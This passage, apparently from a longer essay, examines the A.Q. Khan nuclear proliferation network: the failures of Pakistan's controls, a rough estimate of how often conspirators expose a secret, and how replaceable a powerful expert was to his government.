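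The controls had an early failure. In August 2001, eighteen months after the command authority began work, two retired nuclear scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhry Abdul Majid, met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan. Mahmood had been Khan's first boss on the enrichment project. Neither man is known to have given al-Qaeda anything useful, but both kept their knowledge after losing their access.

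Pakistan also needed many people to make its controls work. By one count that Tertrais cites, the nuclear programme involved 45,000 people, including 6,500 scientists, and the division's own security force had grown to more than 20,000 by the mid-2010s. A ruler with a staff of twenty could copy the rule that guards must not report to the expert they guard, but he might not have enough people to serve as guards.

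Whether the division solved the problem depends on who caused it. If Khan deceived the army, putting his laboratory under an army general was a sensible remedy, but if army chiefs approved the North Korean deal, the reform gave the same institution tighter control of the technology. Tertrais calls the division serious and thinks further deliberate transfers are unlikely while Pakistan and the United States remain allies. Sokolski, in his introduction to the same book, warns that Pakistan might well sell again because some of the pressures that led earlier governments to tolerate Khan remained.

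### An expert the state could disown

The network provides a rough estimate of how often conspirators talk. Tertrais counts about 50 active members. If the network ran from 1987 to 2003 and had an even chance of lasting that long, Grimes's method gives each member a yearly chance of exposing it of about 1 in 1,150. That is close to the 1 in 1,000 in the earlier illustration and much higher than Grimes's own figures.

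The estimate has the same weakness as his, since it starts from a secret that came out. It also assumes that the members were hiding their business from the Pakistani state. If the army chief already knew, a member who reported the North Korean sales to the army would have exposed nothing, and a ruler could learn very little from Pakistan's failure to catch Khan about how well insiders can hide.

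If Pakistan's government was complicit in the North Korean sales, the missing audits may have been deliberate, since a government trading centrifuges for missiles would have had good reason not to keep records. It could also have easily blamed a famous scientist known for his independence. Vetting would not have stopped Khan, because the officials in charge of it would have approved of the sales. The North Korean sales are therefore weak evidence that irreplaceable experts betray their rulers. The Libyan sales are much stronger evidence, and so is the offer to Iraq, though an intelligence note about an offer nobody accepted is limited evidence.

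Even in Khan's case, the harm fell mostly on other countries. He embarrassed Musharraf and lost Pakistan a good deal of trust abroad, but he never tried to overthrow anyone, and centrifuges would have been little use in a coup. Unlike someone with a copied AI model, his buyers also struggled to use what they had bought. Libya first got a single centrifuge to work in 2000, three years after its first complete machines arrived. Iran met the network up to ten times between 1996 and 1999, largely to discuss faulty parts and technical problems.

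Khan may also have been easier to replace than his government believed. In 1976 Pakistan had nobody else who had worked with Urenco's designs. By the time Musharraf forced him out of the laboratory in March 2001, Pakistan had trained a generation of centrifuge engineers, and Kahuta went on enriching uranium without him. His contacts were harder to replace. Tertrais suggests that the government let him keep travelling because he still controlled access to an import network that Pakistan's own programme needed. He remained an official adviser until 31 January 2004, days before his confession.

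Dismissing Khan did not end the business. The large deliveries of P-2 parts to Libya began 21 months after he lost his laboratory, because the factory was in Malaysia, the warehouse was in Dubai and the suppliers already knew what to send. Similarly, a ruler who cancelled a disloyal engineer's password would stop him from changing the palace's systems, but would not stop the foreign companies that maintained them from taking his calls.
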